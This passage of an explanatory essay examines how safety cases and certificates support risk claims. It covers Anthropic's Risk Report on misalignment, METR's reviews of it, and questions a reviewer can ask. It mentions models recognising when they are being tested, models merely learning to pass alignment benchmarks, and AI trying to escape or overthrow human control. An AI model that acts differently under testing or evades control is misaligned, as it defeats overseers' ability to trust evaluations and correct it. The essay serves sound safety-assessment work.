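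A bound on one component could still support a safety case for the whole aircraft. Suppose a camera system is certified to misjudge the runway's position in at most 5% of images, and the aircraft goes off course only after five wrong images in a row. If the errors are independent, five images in a row will all be wrong about three times in ten million. But if fog makes every image wrong on 1% of approaches, the aircraft will go off course on at least that 1%. The average error rate could be below 5% in both cases. Evidence about fog would therefore help much more than a tighter bound.

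Developers have less support for safety claims about the most capable AI models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, none of which is a mathematical guarantee. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that each reason alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

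Four moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would make its test results less reliable, along with its experience with earlier models to the extent that this also came from tests.

The main outside assessment of this argument is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Like Anthropic, they thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, though this was only their best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident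 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

In terms of the formula, Jurkovic and colleagues relied on their judgment that a misaligned model would probably be unable to cause a catastrophe, not on a high probability that the models were aligned. This may have been a good reason in July, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the alignment tests give the same results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. If a misaligned model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If the next model is capable enough to raise that chance to 1 in 10, the risk becomes 1 in 100.

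The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR also judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it when it reviewed another section, on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but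 thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Questions for a reviewer

Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in a safety case, because the people who write it have reasons to believe it. They cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer looking for flaws in a certificate could ask the following questions.

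1. *Which system does the theorem cover?* The developer should name the exact version of the network, its numerical precision and any noise or rounding in the certified version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many firms build on models from other companies, which may update them without notice. A certificate for last month's model doesn't cover this month's.
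2. *How does the developer know that each premise holds?* It may have proved the premise, enforced it in the program, estimated it from samples or simply assumed it. A safety case should state which, premise by premise.
3. *Which way would an error in a constant push the result?* If the developer estimates a Lipschitz constant by taking the largest value in 100 samples, the estimate can be too low but not too high, so the certificate can only err on the unsafe side.
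4. *What if a premise is slightly wrong?* The developer should be able to cite a theorem that limits the damage. If it can't, the reviewer should give the certificate no weight once there is good evidence that the premise is false.
5. *Could a useless procedure get the same certificate?* A deletion method that leaves the network unchanged should not be able to pass, and neither should a scanner that always reports "no tumour".
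6. *What accident could happen without violating the certificate?* If the reviewer can easily describe a serious one, the safety case needs separate evidence against it.
7. *What evidence would remain if the certificate turned out to be worthless?* That evidence determines most of the risk in the formula, so the reviewer should check that it doesn't depend on the same doubtful premise.

### Where the probabilities come from

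One objection is that nobody has measured the 90% in the robot's safety case. The makers chose the number, and they have a reason to choose a high one. Once it appears in a formula beside a certified 10⁻⁵, readers may mistake the result for a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape or overthrow human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

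*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. When people can't avoid a decision, they have to use rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks.

Leaving out the 90% still implies a level of trust in the certificate. A developer who reports the certified 10⁻⁵ as the risk is in effect trusting the certificate completely, and a critic who ignores it is giving it zero trust. Both positions are stronger claims than 90%, but neither person has to defend theirs because the number is never stated.

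Some of the probabilities can also be based on experience. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 out of 20 of the forecaster's predictions of sun have been right, people have reason to put 95% confidence in the next one. Verification software has the beginnings of such a record. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave more than 3,100 answers and received one penalty. Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed, but a reviewer now has some evidence on which to base an estimate. Nobody has a comparable record of how often specifications capture the right hazard.

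Barrett and colleagues also tried having several language models act as a panel of experts who estimate probabilities and explain their reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it doesn't make them accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute probabilities and would use them mainly for less critical systems.

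The makers often don't need an exact figure for how much to trust the certificate. Suppose one reviewer gives the robot's certificate 50% trust and another gives it 99%. After 1,000 clean test shifts, and assuming the tests are valid, the estimated risk of injury per shift is 1.5 in 1,000 at 50% trust and 4 in 100,000 at 99%. If the warehouse can accept 1 injury in 100 shifts, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it can accept only 1 in 10,000, the makers need about 97% trust in the premises. If they can defend only 90%, they could meet the target by extending the clean test record to about 3,300 shifts.
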